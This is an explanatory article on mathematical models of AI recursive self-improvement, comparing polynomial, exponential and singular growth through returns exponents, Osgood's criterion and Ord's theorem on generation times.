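# Bounded and unbounded growth models of machine intelligence: when self-improvement gives polynomial, exponential or faster growth

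## What the models describe and the growth curves they distinguish

Growth models of machine intelligence are equations for how the capability of AI systems changes over time when those systems help to build their successors. This process is usually called recursive self-improvement. Toby Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, uses the term for everything from research in which people still do almost all the work to research in which AI does all of it. The models share a feedback loop in which better systems speed up research and faster research yields better systems. Depending on a model's assumptions, capability may flatten out, rise at a steady pace, double at regular intervals, or double at ever shorter ones.

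The idea goes back to the statistician I. J. Good. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), he imagined a machine that far surpasses any human at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Good thought it more likely than not that someone would build one within the twentieth century, according to a passage in organism.earth's collection of his quotations.

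Even if each machine designs a better one, without end, the explosion that Good called unquestionable does not follow, because he did not say how much better each successor would be. If the first machine scores 100 on some scale and its successors gain 50 points, then 25, then 12.5, and so on, each machine is better than the one before, but none reaches 200. If each successor gains 10 points, the scores have no limit, but the thousandth successor scores only 10,100. If each is 10 per cent better than the last, the thousandth successor scores about 10⁴¹ times as high as the first machine.

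He also did not say how long each successor takes to build. If the gain is still 10 per cent and each generation takes a year, the level doubles roughly every seven years. If the first generation takes a year and each later one takes twice as long as the one before, the first ten take 1,023 years and raise the level from 100 to 259. With the same one-year start, if each takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many generations fit into two years.

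Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, illustrates both quantities with the first nuclear pile, which Enrico Fermi's team ran in Chicago in 1942. The number to watch in a pile is k, the average number of neutrons that one neutron leads to through the fissions it causes. Below 1, the neutron level rose each time the team drew out a control rod and then settled. At k = 1.0006 it climbed without settling and doubled every two minutes. It climbed that slowly only because a small share of the neutrons, about 0.6 per cent, came late, from the decay of fission products. Had the prompt neutrons alone given the same k, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second. So the same multiplication per cycle gives a doubling time more than a thousand times shorter when the cycle is quicker. (Yudkowsky adds that he does not mean this as an argument by analogy; uranium is not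 intelligent.)

The philosopher David Chalmers, whom Yudkowsky quotes, proposed one way to fill the first gap. His "proportionality thesis" holds that an increase in a system's intelligence brings an equal increase in the intelligence of the systems it can design. If this is true, the gains would not dwindle, but the thesis can't be used to predict when they would occur.

### Levels, rates and loops

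Each model represents the level of capability by a number, A. What A measures varies, but in many recent models it is algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the computation needed to reach a given performance. The rate of change, dA/dt, is how much A rises per unit of time. If A is 200 and rises by 10 a year, its percentage growth rate is 5 per cent a year. The doubling time is how long A takes to double, about 14 years at a constant 5 per cent.

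A feedback loop exists when a quantity's rate of change depends on its current level. Economists measure how strong this dependence is with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input changes by one per cent. If one per cent more researchers produce half a per cent more results, the elasticity is 0.5. In the self-improvement loop, the input is A and the output is dA/dt, so an elasticity of 2 means that raising A by one per cent makes improvement about two per cent faster.

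Modellers write the loop down in two ways:

- A differential equation gives the rate of change at every instant: dA/dt = 0.1·A takes a level of 100 to about 272 in ten years.
- A recurrence computes each generation's level from the previous one: Aₙ₊₁ = 1.1·Aₙ takes a level of 100 to about 259 in ten generations.

The small gap between 272 and 259 comes from compounding. In the differential equation, each gain contributes to further growth immediately, while in the recurrence it does so only from the next generation. A recurrence also counts generations rather than years, so plotting growth over time requires a generation time, which is how long one full turn of the loop takes. The choice between the two forms hardly matters for slow growth, but for very fast growth it can determine whether a model reaches infinity at all, which is central to Ord's argument.

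### The classes of growth

The table gives one example of each class. Every example starts at 1 when t = 0.

| Class | Example | Percentage growth rate | t = 5 | t = 9 | t = 10 | t = 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logarithmic | 1 + ln(1 + t) | falls towards zero | 2.8 | 3.3 | 3.4 | 4.0 |
| Linear | 1 + t | falls towards zero | 6 | 10 | 11 | 21 |
| Polynomial | (1 + t)² | falls towards zero | 36 | 100 | 121 | 441 |
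| Exponential | 2ᵗ | constant | 32 | 512 | 1,024 | about 1 million |
| Super-exponential, not singular | e^(0.05t²) | rises without limit, finite at every date | 3.5 | 57 | 148 | about 485 million |
| Singular | 10/(10 − t) | becomes infinite at t = 10 | 2 | 10 | infinite | no value |

Logarithmic growth adds the same amount each time the elapsed time doubles, so equal gains take longer and longer. Linear growth adds the same amount in every unit of time. Polynomial growth follows a fixed power of time, such as t² or t¹⁰, and linear growth is the case where the power is 1. Exponential growth has a constant percentage rate, and so a constant doubling time. Growth is super-exponential if it eventually overtakes every exponential, and singular if it also reaches infinity at a finite date. Hyperbolic growth, in the table's last row, is the best-known singular case.

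At t = 5 the singular process is the lowest of the six, below the logarithm. It only catches up with the straight line at t = 9, and it becomes infinite at t = 10. The super-exponential example also trails the plain exponential until about t = 14. It comes from Ord, who imagines an AI measure that grows by 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the one after. If this pattern continued, the level would follow e^(0.05t²), which is finite at every date, although a reader used to the simplest equations might mistake the first few months for the start of a hyperbola.

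Any exponential eventually passes any polynomial because its percentage growth rate stays constant while the polynomial's falls towards zero. The growth rate of t¹⁰ is 10/t, which is 100 per cent per unit of time at t = 10, 10 per cent at t = 100 and 1 per cent at t = 1,000. The growth rate of 2ᵗ stays at about 69 per cent, compounded continuously. Once the polynomial's rate drops below the exponential's, the ratio of the exponential to the polynomial grows without limit.

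An exponential can take a long time to overtake a polynomial. At t = 10, t¹⁰ is ten billion and 2ᵗ is 1,024. The ratio of the polynomial to the exponential peaks at about 18 million near t = 14, and the exponential doesn't catch up until about t = 59, when both are near 5 × 10¹⁷. If the exponential doubled every ten units of time instead of every one, it would catch up at about t = 996. If the units are years, a forecaster looking a few decades ahead has more reason to worry about the polynomial.

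### Ceilings and speed

Fast growth and unbounded growth are separate properties, though the word "explosion" suggests both. The logarithmic curve in the table grows without bound, but it reaches 20 only when t is about 178 million, while the straight line reaches 20 at t = 19.

Logistic growth is bounded. Its rate of change is proportional both to the current level and to the room left below a ceiling, so the curve starts out exponential and flattens as it nears the ceiling. For example, a process that begins at 1, initially doubles every unit of time, and has a ceiling of one million reaches 1,023 at t = 10, compared with 1,024 for pure exponential growth. At t = 20 it reaches about 512,000, roughly half the exponential's value, and by t = 30 it is nearly flat. Sandberg (2010), in *An overview of models of technological singularity*, suggests the logistic equation for knowledge in a universe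 that holds only finitely many useful facts. Hardware and training data, among other things, could also impose a ceiling.

Growth can also be slow and bounded, a possibility Yudkowsky sketches as the "intelligence fizzle". Suppose an AI invests an amount of cognitive work w in improving itself and gets back only log(w), because most search problems grow exponentially harder. Adding this return to the original work and investing the total gives log(w + log(w)). For w = 100, with natural logarithms, the first three returns are 4.61, 4.65 and 4.65, so improvement has almost stopped after one round. The logarithm here relates returns to investment, unlike the logarithmic growth over time in the table, which never ends.

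The class of curve does not determine how fast growth is in calendar time. A blog post from Princeton's Center for Information Technology Policy gives the example of a savings account at 1 per cent interest, which grows exponentially but takes about 70 years to double. Conversely, Ord considers AI that merely runs the human-only course of progress ten times faster. The curve would keep its shape, so linear progress would stay linear, but society would have to absorb a decade of progress every year. He thinks many of the dangers people associate with an explosion would already arise in that case.

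### Models since 1985, and their infinities

Solomonoff (1985) gave an early set of equations in *The time scale of artificial intelligence*. In his model, machines join the community of computer scientists and speed up the fall in the price of computing, which makes it possible to buy more machines. The roboticist Hans Moravec worked out related models in 1999 and 2003, in which computers add to the world's knowledge and that knowledge speeds up computers. Sandberg surveyed the field in 2010, and much of his work was sorting out vocabulary. He found nine meanings of "technological singularity" in use, including accelerating change, a horizon past which nobody can predict, and the inflexion point of an S-curve. His firmest finding was that even small increasing returns can produce radical growth. But most of the models he collected described populations, cities or whole economies, and he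 remarked on a "notable lack of models" of an intelligence explosion itself.

Three years later, Yudkowsky took up that gap by recasting Good's claim as a question about "returns on cognitive reinvestment", and left the shape of the curve as an open problem. In *Takeoff Speed: Simple Asymptotics in a Toy Model*, Aaron Roth (2018) showed how easily diminishing returns on research turn the supposed exponential growth into polynomial growth. In the 2020s, economists and forecasters adapted a theory of economic growth in which new ideas become harder to find, often using A for the efficiency of AI software. Ord objects that this describes an explosion of efficiency or labour, not yet of intelligence, though he accepts it as something of a lower bound. He adds the generation time, which differential equations leave out.

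Many of these models reach infinity, but hardly any author expects that to happen in reality. Solomonoff wrote that infinities in science usually show that the equations are breaking down. His own equations gave an infinite research community after about eleven years, but he predicted only that it would grow by a factor of at least 100. Sandberg lists literally infinite progress among his nine meanings and notes that few people, if any, find it plausible. He observes that Newton's and Einstein's theories of gravity also contain singularities, which physicists interpret as the limits of where the theories apply.

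The economists Hakenes and Irmen, whose work Sandberg discusses, called a law of knowledge growth plausible only if knowledge never reaches infinity or starts from zero at a finite date. Only exponential growth meets both conditions in the family of equations they studied. Sandberg replies that a simple model need not hold for all time, and he seems to be right. Exponential growth that uses up physical resources cannot continue forever either, because the volume of space within reach grows no faster than the cube of time.

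Growth can be faster than exponential without ever becoming infinite. For example, e^(0.05t²) eventually exceeds every exponential but is finite at every date. The Princeton CITP post rejects both a literal infinity and faster-than-exponential growth, and settles on exponential growth as the obvious hypothesis, but rejecting the infinity would not justify rejecting faster-than-exponential growth. A model that predicts an infinity must fail at some point, but it may still be useful before then. Ord notes that if capability levels off only many orders of magnitude above its starting point, a hyperbola could fit for a short time and still cover a very large range of capability.

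## How the returns exponent decides the curve

A common model of self-improvement is the differential equation dA/dt = k·A^p, where A is the level of machine intelligence. The constant k sets the pace, and the returns exponent p determines how strongly the current level affects the rate of improvement. When A doubles, improvement becomes 2^p times as fast: about 1.4 times for p = 0.5, twice for p = 1 and 2.8 times for p = 1.5. If p = 0, the level has no effect on the rate, and if p is negative, each gain slows the next.

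### Solving the equation

The first step is to put everything that involves A on one side: dA/A^p = k·dt. Adding up the left side from the starting level A₀ to the level at time t gives (A^(1−p) − A₀^(1−p))/(1−p), provided p is not 1. The right side adds up to kt. Rearranging gives

A = [A₀^(1−p) + (1−p)kt]^(1/(1−p)).

A^(1−p) is easier to follow than A because it changes by the same amount, (1−p)k, every year. For p = 0.5, the square root of A grows linearly, so A grows quadratically. For p = 0.9, the tenth root of A grows linearly, so A grows like t¹⁰. Any p below 1 gives polynomial growth of degree 1/(1−p). For p = −1, the degree is one half, so A grows like the square root of time. This growth keeps slowing down but never stops, so no choice of p produces a ceiling.

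For p = 1, integrating gives ln A − ln A₀ = kt, so A grows exponentially as A = A₀e^(kt).

For p above 1, the power 1−p is negative, so the quantity that moves in a straight line is 1/A^(p−1), and it moves downwards. It starts at 1/A₀^(p−1), loses (p−1)k a year, and reaches zero at

t* = A₀^(1−p)/((p−1)k).

For example, if p = 2, A₀ = 1 and k = 0.1, then 1/A starts at 1, falls by 0.1 each year and reaches zero after 10 years, at which point A is infinite.

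The time to reach infinity, t*, depends only on the exponent p and the initial growth rate. That rate is g₀ = k·A₀^(p−1), and t* = 1/((p−1)g₀). A process that starts at 20 per cent a year (compounded continuously) with p = 1.5 reaches infinity after ten years, whatever the units of A.

Kendiukhov (2020), in *A Finite-Time Technological Singularity Model With Artificial Intelligence Self-Improvement*, used this to estimate a date. He assumed that human engineers improve AI at a constant percentage rate until it matches them, and that AI then takes over the engineering with p = 2. He used processor performance as a crude measure of AI, assumed it doubled every 18 months, or grew at 46 per cent a year, and guessed that the human brain was 100 times more powerful. Human engineers would close that gap in about ten years, and AI would then reach infinity in another 1/0.46, or about 2.2, years,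 around 2030. He regarded this date as an illustration and a lower bound.

If Kendiukhov's guess about the brain is wrong by a factor of ten, the date moves by less than five years. The exponent p affects the date much more. With the same growth rate at the handover, the infinity would come about 22 years later if p = 1.1, compared with 2.2 years if p = 2, and it would never come if p = 1. Kendiukhov points out that the trend before the handover can't be used to determine the exponent, because some value of k will fit that trend whatever the exponent is. Random shocks make the date more uncertain still. In his simulations with p = 2, the infinity came after 25 periods without shocks. With shocks, it came anywhere between 25 and 200 periods, and in some runs it had not come by period 200.

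### How long a given gain takes

In the table below, A₀ = 1 and k = 1 a year, so every process initially grows at 100 per cent a year and only p differs. Times are in years.

| p | Growth | Tenfold gain | Thousandfold gain | Millionfold gain | Infinity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | linear | 9 | 999 | 999,999 | never |
| 0.5 | like t² | 4.3 | 61 | 1,998 | never |
| 0.9 | like t¹⁰ | 2.6 | 10 | 30 | never |
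| 0.99 | like t¹⁰⁰ | 2.3 | 7.2 | 14.8 | never |
| 1 | exponential | 2.3 | 6.9 | 13.8 | never |
| 1.01 | singular | 2.3 | 6.7 | 12.9 | 100 |
| 1.1 | singular | 2.1 | 5.0 | 7.5 | 10 |
| 1.5 | singular | 1.4 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

Two polynomial curves can differ far more than a polynomial and an exponential do. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.9 cuts the time to a millionfold gain from 1,998 years to 30, while raising it further to 1, where growth is exponential, only cuts the time to 13.8 years. Close to p = 1, the class of growth makes little difference to this time. The process with p = 0.99 stays finite forever and the one with p = 1.01 becomes infinite in year 100, yet they reach a millionfold gain within two years of each other.

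The percentage growth rate equals k·A^(p−1), so for p below 1 it halves each time A rises by a factor of 2^(1/(1−p)). For p = 0.5 that factor is 4, and percentage growth soon becomes very slow. For p = 0.9 it is 1,024. For p = 0.99 it is about 10³⁰, so a process that hits a physical limit after a millionfold gain would reach that limit long before its growth rate halved. Knowing that such a process is polynomial is therefore almost no help in forecasting it.

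### Roth's model of research and intelligence

Aaron Roth's 2018 toy model leads to the same equation but tracks two quantities, accumulated research R and intelligence I. The system does research at a rate equal to its intelligence, so dR/dt = I. Its intelligence is some function f of accumulated research, so I = f(R). Together these give dR/dt = f(R). If f(R) = R^a, this is the power-law equation for R, with k = 1 and p = a.

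Roth tried five functions. With f(x) = x, twice the work produces twice the result. The other four have diminishing returns, and log x is the most pessimistic assumption. Each process in the table starts from R = 1, except the last, which starts from R = 2 because log 1 is zero and research would never begin.

| f(x) | Research R | Intelligence I | I at t = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | e^t | e^t | about 10⁴³⁴ |
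| x^(2/3) | (1 + t/3)³ | (1 + t/3)² | about 112,000 |
| √x | (1 + t/2)² | 1 + t/2 | 501 |
| x^(1/3) | (1 + 2t/3)^(3/2) | (1 + 2t/3)^(1/2) | 26 |
| log x | roughly t·log t | roughly log t | 9 |

Research speeds up in every row because intelligence keeps rising, but growth is exponential only in the first row. In the last row, intelligence is still below 17 at t = 1,000,000 and would take about 370 billion units of time to reach 30.

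For f(x) = x^(1−ε), where ε measures how strongly returns diminish, Roth gives the solution I(t) = ((1 + εt)^(1/ε))^(1−ε). The inner part, (1 + εt)^(1/ε), is R, which has degree 1/ε. Raising R to the power 1−ε lowers the degree by one, as it must, because I is the rate of change of R. For example, if R grows like t³, I grows like t².

Roth describes growth in the x^(2/3) case as slower than quadratic, but his formula with ε = 1/3 gives (1 + t/3)², which is quadratic. The plotted curve may have misled him because it is only about a ninth as high as t² at t = 1,000.

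The same loop also has two returns exponents, one for research and one for intelligence. If f(x) = x^a, research has p = a, while intelligence obeys dI/dt = a·I^(2−1/a), so its exponent is 2 − 1/a. For a = 2/3 the exponents are 2/3 and 1/2. For a = 1/3 they are 1/3 and −1, so research accelerates while intelligence gains slow down. Someone who thinks capability lies in what a system knows, and so in R, will see faster growth than Roth does in the same model. Both exponents equal 1 when a = 1, so both quantities have polynomial growth below that value, exponential growth at it and singular growth above it.

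Roth concluded that an exponential explosion requires AI research to be one of the rare tasks with no diminishing returns, which he thought unlikely. The algebra is right, but how much it matters depends on the size of ε. With ε = 1/3, a millionfold gain in intelligence takes about 300 units of time. With ε = 0.01 it takes about 15, close to the 13.8 for exponential growth, so returns that diminish only slightly give little reason to be less worried.

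### Recalcitrance

Hoffman's *Modeling intelligence as a project-specific factor of production* works through a model from Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) that expresses the exponent in terms of "recalcitrance", the work needed to raise a system's intelligence by one unit. The speed of progress is the work going into the system divided by its recalcitrance. At first a human team does most of the work. If the system's own contribution becomes much larger than the team's, the work is proportional to the system's intelligence, I, and dI/dt = k·I/recalcitrance.

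- If recalcitrance is constant, growth is exponential.
- If it falls as 1/I, the equation becomes dI/dt = k·I², and growth is singular.
- If it rises in proportion to I, the two effects cancel, and intelligence rises in a straight line.

If recalcitrance is proportional to I^(1−p), the returns exponent is p. Progress can therefore accelerate even as the system gets harder to improve, as long as the difficulty rises more slowly than intelligence. For instance, if recalcitrance rises as the square root of I, p is 0.5 and growth is quadratic.

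Bostrom considers falling recalcitrance because a fixed team might double a system's capability at regular intervals. Each doubling adds twice as much capability as the last for the same work, so the work needed per unit must halve each time. Once the system does the work itself, p is 2. Hoffman doubts that computing hardware, Bostrom's example, fits this description, because the industry has put more and more resources into it. He cites a 2013 study by Nagy and colleagues of industries with exponentially falling costs, in which production took less time to double than costs took to halve. If experience and effort drove the falling costs, a constant team would not have achieved them.

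His doubt can be put into a formula. Suppose capability has grown exponentially at a rate g a year, the effort behind it has grown at a rate h, and doubling the effort doubles the rate of progress. Recalcitrance must then have changed in proportion to I^(h/g − 1), and when the system takes over the work, p = 2 − h/g. The same exponential history can therefore lead to different kinds of growth after the takeover, depending on how fast effort grew. A fixed team gives p = 2, as Bostrom has it. If effort grew half as fast as capability, p is 1.5 and growth is still faster than exponential. If it grew just as fast, p is 1 and growth is exponential. If it grew faster, p is below 1 and growth is only polynomial.

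### Yudkowsky's case for strong returns

Yudkowsky argues for strong returns using a procedure he calls "folding in". He takes a record of how some system improved under steady outside effort, then asks what would happen if the improving system supplied that effort itself.

His simplest example is Moore's Law, taken here as a doubling of computing speed every 18 months. If the researchers themselves ran on the latest computers, the next doubling would take 18 months, the one after it 9, then 4.5, and infinitely many doublings would fit into 36 months. As a differential equation, let y be the time that the researchers experience. Computing speed grows as e^y, and the researchers' time passes at the speed of their computers, so dy/dt = e^y. Speed then follows a hyperbola with p = 2. (With the same starting pace, this version reaches infinity after 26 months rather than 36, because every gain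 in speed helps at once instead of at the end of a doubling.)

Yudkowsky doesn't trust the number, and he expects better algorithms to matter more than faster chips. He uses the example to argue that chips did not become harder to improve quickly enough to stop accelerating researchers from producing an explosion. If they had, human engineers, whose brains never sped up, should have made only sub-exponential progress, but their progress was exponential. This argument assumes a constant number of engineers. If their number had grown as fast as chip performance, p would be 2 − 1 = 1, and exponential progress in the past would lead to at most exponential progress in the future. Yudkowsky notes that Intel spent exponentially more on each generation of chips, but that the chips improved faster than the spending rose, which puts p for chip speed between 1 and 2.

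Yudkowsky makes a broader argument from human evolution. Natural selection worked on our ancestors' brains with roughly constant pressure, and it did not need ten times as long to get from *Homo erectus* to *Homo sapiens* as from *Australopithecus* to *Homo erectus*. He infers that intelligence rose at least in proportion to the accumulated pressure. If a mind's own ability replaces that pressure, its intelligence should follow the same curve at an ever faster pace. This is Roth's equation, with accumulated selection in place of accumulated research. Yudkowsky disagrees with Roth about f, which he takes to be linear or somewhat better than linear.

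The fossil record can't support such a precise conclusion. Yudkowsky himself calls the comparison "incredibly oversimplified", and nobody has a scale for checking whether the later step was as large as the earlier one. The record is evidence against f(x) = log x, under which each further step would have taken several times as long as the last. It is much weaker evidence for choosing between x and x^(2/3), which in Roth's model give exponential and quadratic growth respectively.

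Yudkowsky's other evidence is mixed. Exponentially more computing power gives a chess program only linear gains in its Elo rating, the standard score of playing strength. The number of scientific papers grows exponentially, but he suspects that progress in many fields is roughly constant. World output, by contrast, has grown faster than population. He does not think any one of these should serve as the model for AI. Each measures the returns on a particular kind of investment, and a good theory would have to fit them all.

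### Diminishing returns and multiplicative gains

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, Thorstad (2024) argues that defenders of an intelligence explosion have not supported the growth assumptions they rely on. Diminishing returns are one of his several reasons for doubt. According to a summary of the paper, he rejects Bostrom's suggestion that machine intelligence has in effect been doubling every 18 months. Computing power has grown at roughly that pace, but intelligence has grown much more slowly. Each doubling of hardware has produced a smaller proportional gain in intelligence, so recalcitrance has been rising, whereas Bostrom's argument requires it to fall.

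Roth and Thorstad both argue from past experience that returns diminish. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied to Roth's post that it was wrong about what counts as undiminished returns. In Roth's most favourable case, a given amount of research always adds the same number of units of intelligence. Christiano thought that a clever trick raising efficiency by 10 per cent was at least as natural as one raising it by one unit, and more common in practice. On that view, each trick adds more than the last because it raises a higher level by the same percentage.

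If every trick gives a 10 per cent gain and no trick is harder to find than the one before, the feedback is much stronger than in Roth's linear case. Tricks arrive at a rate proportional to A, and each adds an amount proportional to A, so dA/dt is proportional to A² and p is 2. The blogger Scott Alexander assumes this in the passage Roth set out to examine, although Roth tested his claim with weaker breakthroughs. Alexander imagines an AI that starts with forty breakthroughs a year and becomes 10 per cent faster with each one. He calls the loop exponential, but the intervals between breakthroughs shrink so quickly that infinitely many would fit into about 100 days.

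Tricks presumably get harder to find as A rises. Suppose the research needed for another 1 per cent gain rises in proportion to A^β, where β is the depletion parameter. Research proceeds at a rate proportional to A, so the percentage growth rate is proportional to A^(1−β), and p = 2 − β. With β = 0.5, the research needed for the next 1 per cent doubles each time A quadruples, but growth is still singular. Growth is exponential at β = 1 and polynomial only above that.

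Roth's case without diminishing returns is β = 1. In this linear model, going from 100 to 101 takes one unit of research and going from 200 to 202 takes two, although both are gains of 1 per cent. Even under his supposedly extreme assumption, then, each percentage gain requires steadily more research. The case x^(2/3) corresponds to β = 1.5 and √x to β = 2. Diminishing returns to research therefore do not by themselves rule out exponential or even singular growth. Growth is slower than exponential only if improvements become harder faster than the improved system's capacity for research rises.

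Roth agreed in his answer that linear feedback is more plausible if breakthroughs produce multiplicative gains, and called this "a simple point that I hadn't thought about".

Christiano said that one has to look at data, and he did not claim that the argument settles the exponent. His main example was semiconductors, where output and research spending had both grown exponentially, but spending more slowly. In Roth's model that means f(x) = x^a with a above 1. Christiano also expected a growing stock of machines to strengthen the feedback. Hoffman points out that falling computing costs partly reflect technical progress in the wider economy, so crediting all of the gain to the industry's own research makes its returns look too high.

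The argument from diminishing returns is weaker for efficiency than for intelligence. Efficiency is a ratio, so a saving of 10 per cent means the same thing at every level, and Christiano has this kind of quantity in mind. Thorstad is writing about general intelligence, which has no agreed units. If intelligence rises by a fixed number of points with each doubling of hardware, his evidence shows that each extra point takes more hardware than the last. It does not show how much each extra point speeds up research, and the loop depends on both. His request for positive evidence is better justified, since Christiano's reply shows only that p could be above 1.

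### Growth rates that are not powers

In general, the speed of improvement is some function of the level A, dA/dt = f(A), which need not be a power of A. One can still measure a local exponent near any level, which is the elasticity of f at that level, but this exponent can change as A grows.

Yudkowsky expects any self-improving system either to get stuck without outside help or to break through into rapid growth, with few cases in between. A pure power law can't produce this split, because the starting level affects the speed of early gains but not whether growth reaches infinity in finite time. A threshold appears if, for example, research adds A² a year and upkeep subtracts A, so that f(A) = A² − A. A system that starts at 0.9 then declines, while one that starts at 1.1 reaches infinity in 2.4 years.

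Whether A becomes infinite at a finite date depends on a sum. At level A, the system needs a time of dA/f(A) to climb a small step dA. Adding up the steps from the starting level to infinity gives

t* = ∫ dA/f(A), taken from A₀ to ∞.

The system climbs past every level before a finite date t* if and only if the integral is finite. This test is Osgood's criterion, which Roth credits Hadi Elzayn with pointing out to him. Kendiukhov derived the same condition, and Ord calls it the "blow-up condition" in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*. Ord adds that f must stay positive at every level from A₀ upwards, since otherwise the climb stalls.

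With f(A) = A, each doubling takes 0.69 years, so infinitely many doublings would take infinite time. With f(A) = A^1.5 and a start at 1, the first three doublings take 0.59, 0.41 and 0.29 years, and each later one takes about 71 per cent as long as the one before. Infinitely many doublings then take a total of 2 years, which is the t* in the table of exponents.

The function f(A) = A·log A falls between these two cases. Starting from 2, the doublings take 0.69, 0.41, 0.29 and 0.22 years, and the hundredth takes less than four days. The doubling time shrinks towards zero, so growth is faster than any exponential. But the times shrink only about as fast as 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/4 and so on, and a sum of that kind has no limit. Reaching 2^1,000 takes 6.9 years and reaching 2^1,000,000, a number with about 300,000 digits, takes 13.8. The solution is A₀ raised to the power e^t, a double exponential,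 which is finite at every date. (A₀ has to be above 1, because at 1 the logarithm is zero and nothing happens.)

Under a pure power law, growth cannot be faster than exponential and stay finite, since every p above 1 leads to infinity in finite time. With other functions, a small change can decide whether growth reaches infinity. Squaring the logarithm in A·log A, so that f(A) = A·(log A)², makes growth reach infinity after 1.4 years from a start at 2. Multiplying A·log A by the logarithm of the logarithm instead gives a triple exponential, which stays finite, and Ord shows that one can keep adding such factors indefinitely without reaching infinity. Kendiukhov regrets that there is no boundary function to compare all the others against.

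The local exponent is not enough to tell whether a process reaches infinity in finite time. When f is A·log A, the exponent is 1 + 1/log A, which is about 1.14 at A = 1,000 and 1.07 at a million. It always stays above 1, but the process never reaches infinity. The exponent also falls towards 1 when f is A·(log A)², even though that process does reach infinity in finite time. Ord concludes that without a strong assumption about the form of f, returns measured over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out an infinity. He still counts a measured exponent above 1 as some evidence for one.

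Singular curves also differ in how late their rise comes. With f(A) = e^A, growth is singular but lags behind every hyperbola until just before the end. In Yudkowsky's example, the researchers' experienced time y grows this way, although their computers' speed follows an ordinary hyperbola. With f(A) = A·(log A)², growth instead outruns every hyperbola, but less of its rise comes in the last moment.

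### Is exponential growth a knife edge?

In the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, growth is exponential only when p is exactly 1. A slightly smaller p gives polynomial growth, and a slightly larger one makes A infinite in finite time. Roth called exponential growth a knife edge, a term economists also use. If p could be any number in some range, the probability that it is exactly 1 would be zero.

Over a finite range, growth can be nearly exponential even if p is not exactly 1. For a thousandfold gain, any p between about 0.97 and 1.03 gives a time within roughly 10 per cent of the exponential's. For a millionfold gain, the band narrows to about 0.985 to 1.015. Few forecasts of AI are accurate to 10 per cent, so a forecaster could treat growth in this band as exponential without noticeable error. The band is still narrow enough that p would be unlikely to fall within it by chance.

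The argument also assumes that f is a power of A. Ord objects that the conclusion depends mostly on this assumption, and he describes how A·log A could arise. If A is the number of AI researchers, and each one's productivity is proportional to log A because they learn a little from one another's results, then their total output is proportional to A·log A. This doesn't require setting an exponent to a particular value. He admits that the case is still narrow, since duplicated work or a dwindling supply of ideas could easily move growth away from A·log A.

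Exponential growth can also arise without fine adjustment if something limits the percentage growth rate. Take f(A) = 10A²/(10 + A). At low levels this is close to A², and growth appears to be heading for infinity in finite time. As A rises far above 10, growth approaches ten times the current level per year, and the curve becomes exponential. A limit of 5 or 500 in place of 10 would also lead to exponential growth. The outcome then depends on whether such a limit exists, for example because training a new system always takes some minimum time. Measurements made well below the limit would show an exponent of about 2 and give little sign that the limit exists.

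## Step-by-step models and the time each cycle takes

In the equation dA/dt = k·A^p, every gain speeds up research the moment it occurs. A real AI system helps to build its successor only after developers have trained, tested and deployed it. A recurrence allows for this by raising the level in steps, one for each turn of the improvement loop:

Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + k·Aₙ^p,

where Aₙ is the level after n generations.

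### The two forms side by side

The table compares the recurrence with the differential equation for k = 1, a starting level of 1 and one generation per unit of time.

| p | Recurrence, n = 5 | Equation, t = 5 | Recurrence, n = 10 | Equation, t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10.3 | 12.3 | 31 | 36 |
| 1 | 32 | 148 | 1,024 | 22,026 |
| 1.1 | 47 | 1,024 | about 7,900 | infinite |
| 2 | 3,263,442 | no value | a 209-digit number | no value |

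For p = 0.5, both curves grow quadratically in the long run, roughly as t²/4. The recurrence is 14 per cent below the other curve after ten generations, but only 4 per cent below it after a hundred.

For p = 1, the recurrence gives 2ⁿ and the equation gives e^t. Both are exponential. Their ratio grows without bound, but lowering k in the equation from 1 to ln 2 (about 0.69) makes them agree exactly. They differ only in the value of k, which a modeller would have to estimate anyway.

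For p = 2, no value of k makes the recurrence and the equation agree. The recurrence runs 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, 3,263,442, and the number of digits roughly doubles with each generation. This growth is double exponential but finite at every step. The equation reaches infinity at t = 1, when the recurrence has only reached 2, and a smaller k would only delay this.

The gap comes from how often the gains compound. Suppose there are ten cycles per unit of time and each adds a tenth as much, so that Aₙ₊₁ = Aₙ + 0.1·Aₙ². The level at t = 1 is then 6.1 instead of 2. With a hundred cycles it is about 30, and with a thousand about 193. More cycles always give a higher level, but it is infinite only in the limit where a cycle takes no time. Using dA/dt = A² therefore means assuming something about how long AI development takes, as well as about its returns.

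### Why a fixed cycle rules out infinity

If every generation takes a year, only ten are complete by year 10. Each adds a finite amount to a finite level, so the level is finite in year 10 and at every other date, however quickly the gains grow. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Toby Ord considers a gain of e^A per generation, where A is the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 3.7, then 45, then about 3 × 10¹⁹. The next value is still finite, though it has more than 10¹⁹ digits. The same argument applies when generation times vary, as long as they never fall below some minimum greater than zero.

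If each cycle takes a fixed time and the gain per cycle rises more than in proportion to the level, growth is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time. In differential equation models, this kind of growth is unusual and requires functions such as A·log A. Ord considers it the default once a model includes the length of the cycle.

In the recurrence with p = 2 and one-year generations, the average doubling time is 12 months in the first generation, then 7.6, 4.3, 2.2 and 1.1 months. It approaches zero, as it would before a singularity, although each generation still takes a year. A forecaster who tracks only doubling times therefore cannot tell this growth from growth that leads to a singularity.

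### Ord's theorem

Generation times could also shrink, since a better system may work faster. Ord therefore gives each generation its own duration, Tₙ, and its own gain, ΔAₙ, and proves that the level reaches infinity at a finite date if and only if two conditions hold:

- The durations T₁ + T₂ + T₃ + … have a finite sum. He calls this the Zeno condition, after the Greek philosopher whose paradoxes fit infinitely many steps into a finite time.
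- The gains ΔA₁ + ΔA₂ + ΔA₃ + … have an infinite sum. He calls this the boundlessness condition.

If the durations have no finite sum, only finitely many generations finish before any given date, so the level is still finite then. If the gains have a finite sum, the level stays below a ceiling even after infinitely many generations. If the durations have a finite sum but the gains do not, infinitely many generations finish by some date, and the level passes every finite value before that date.

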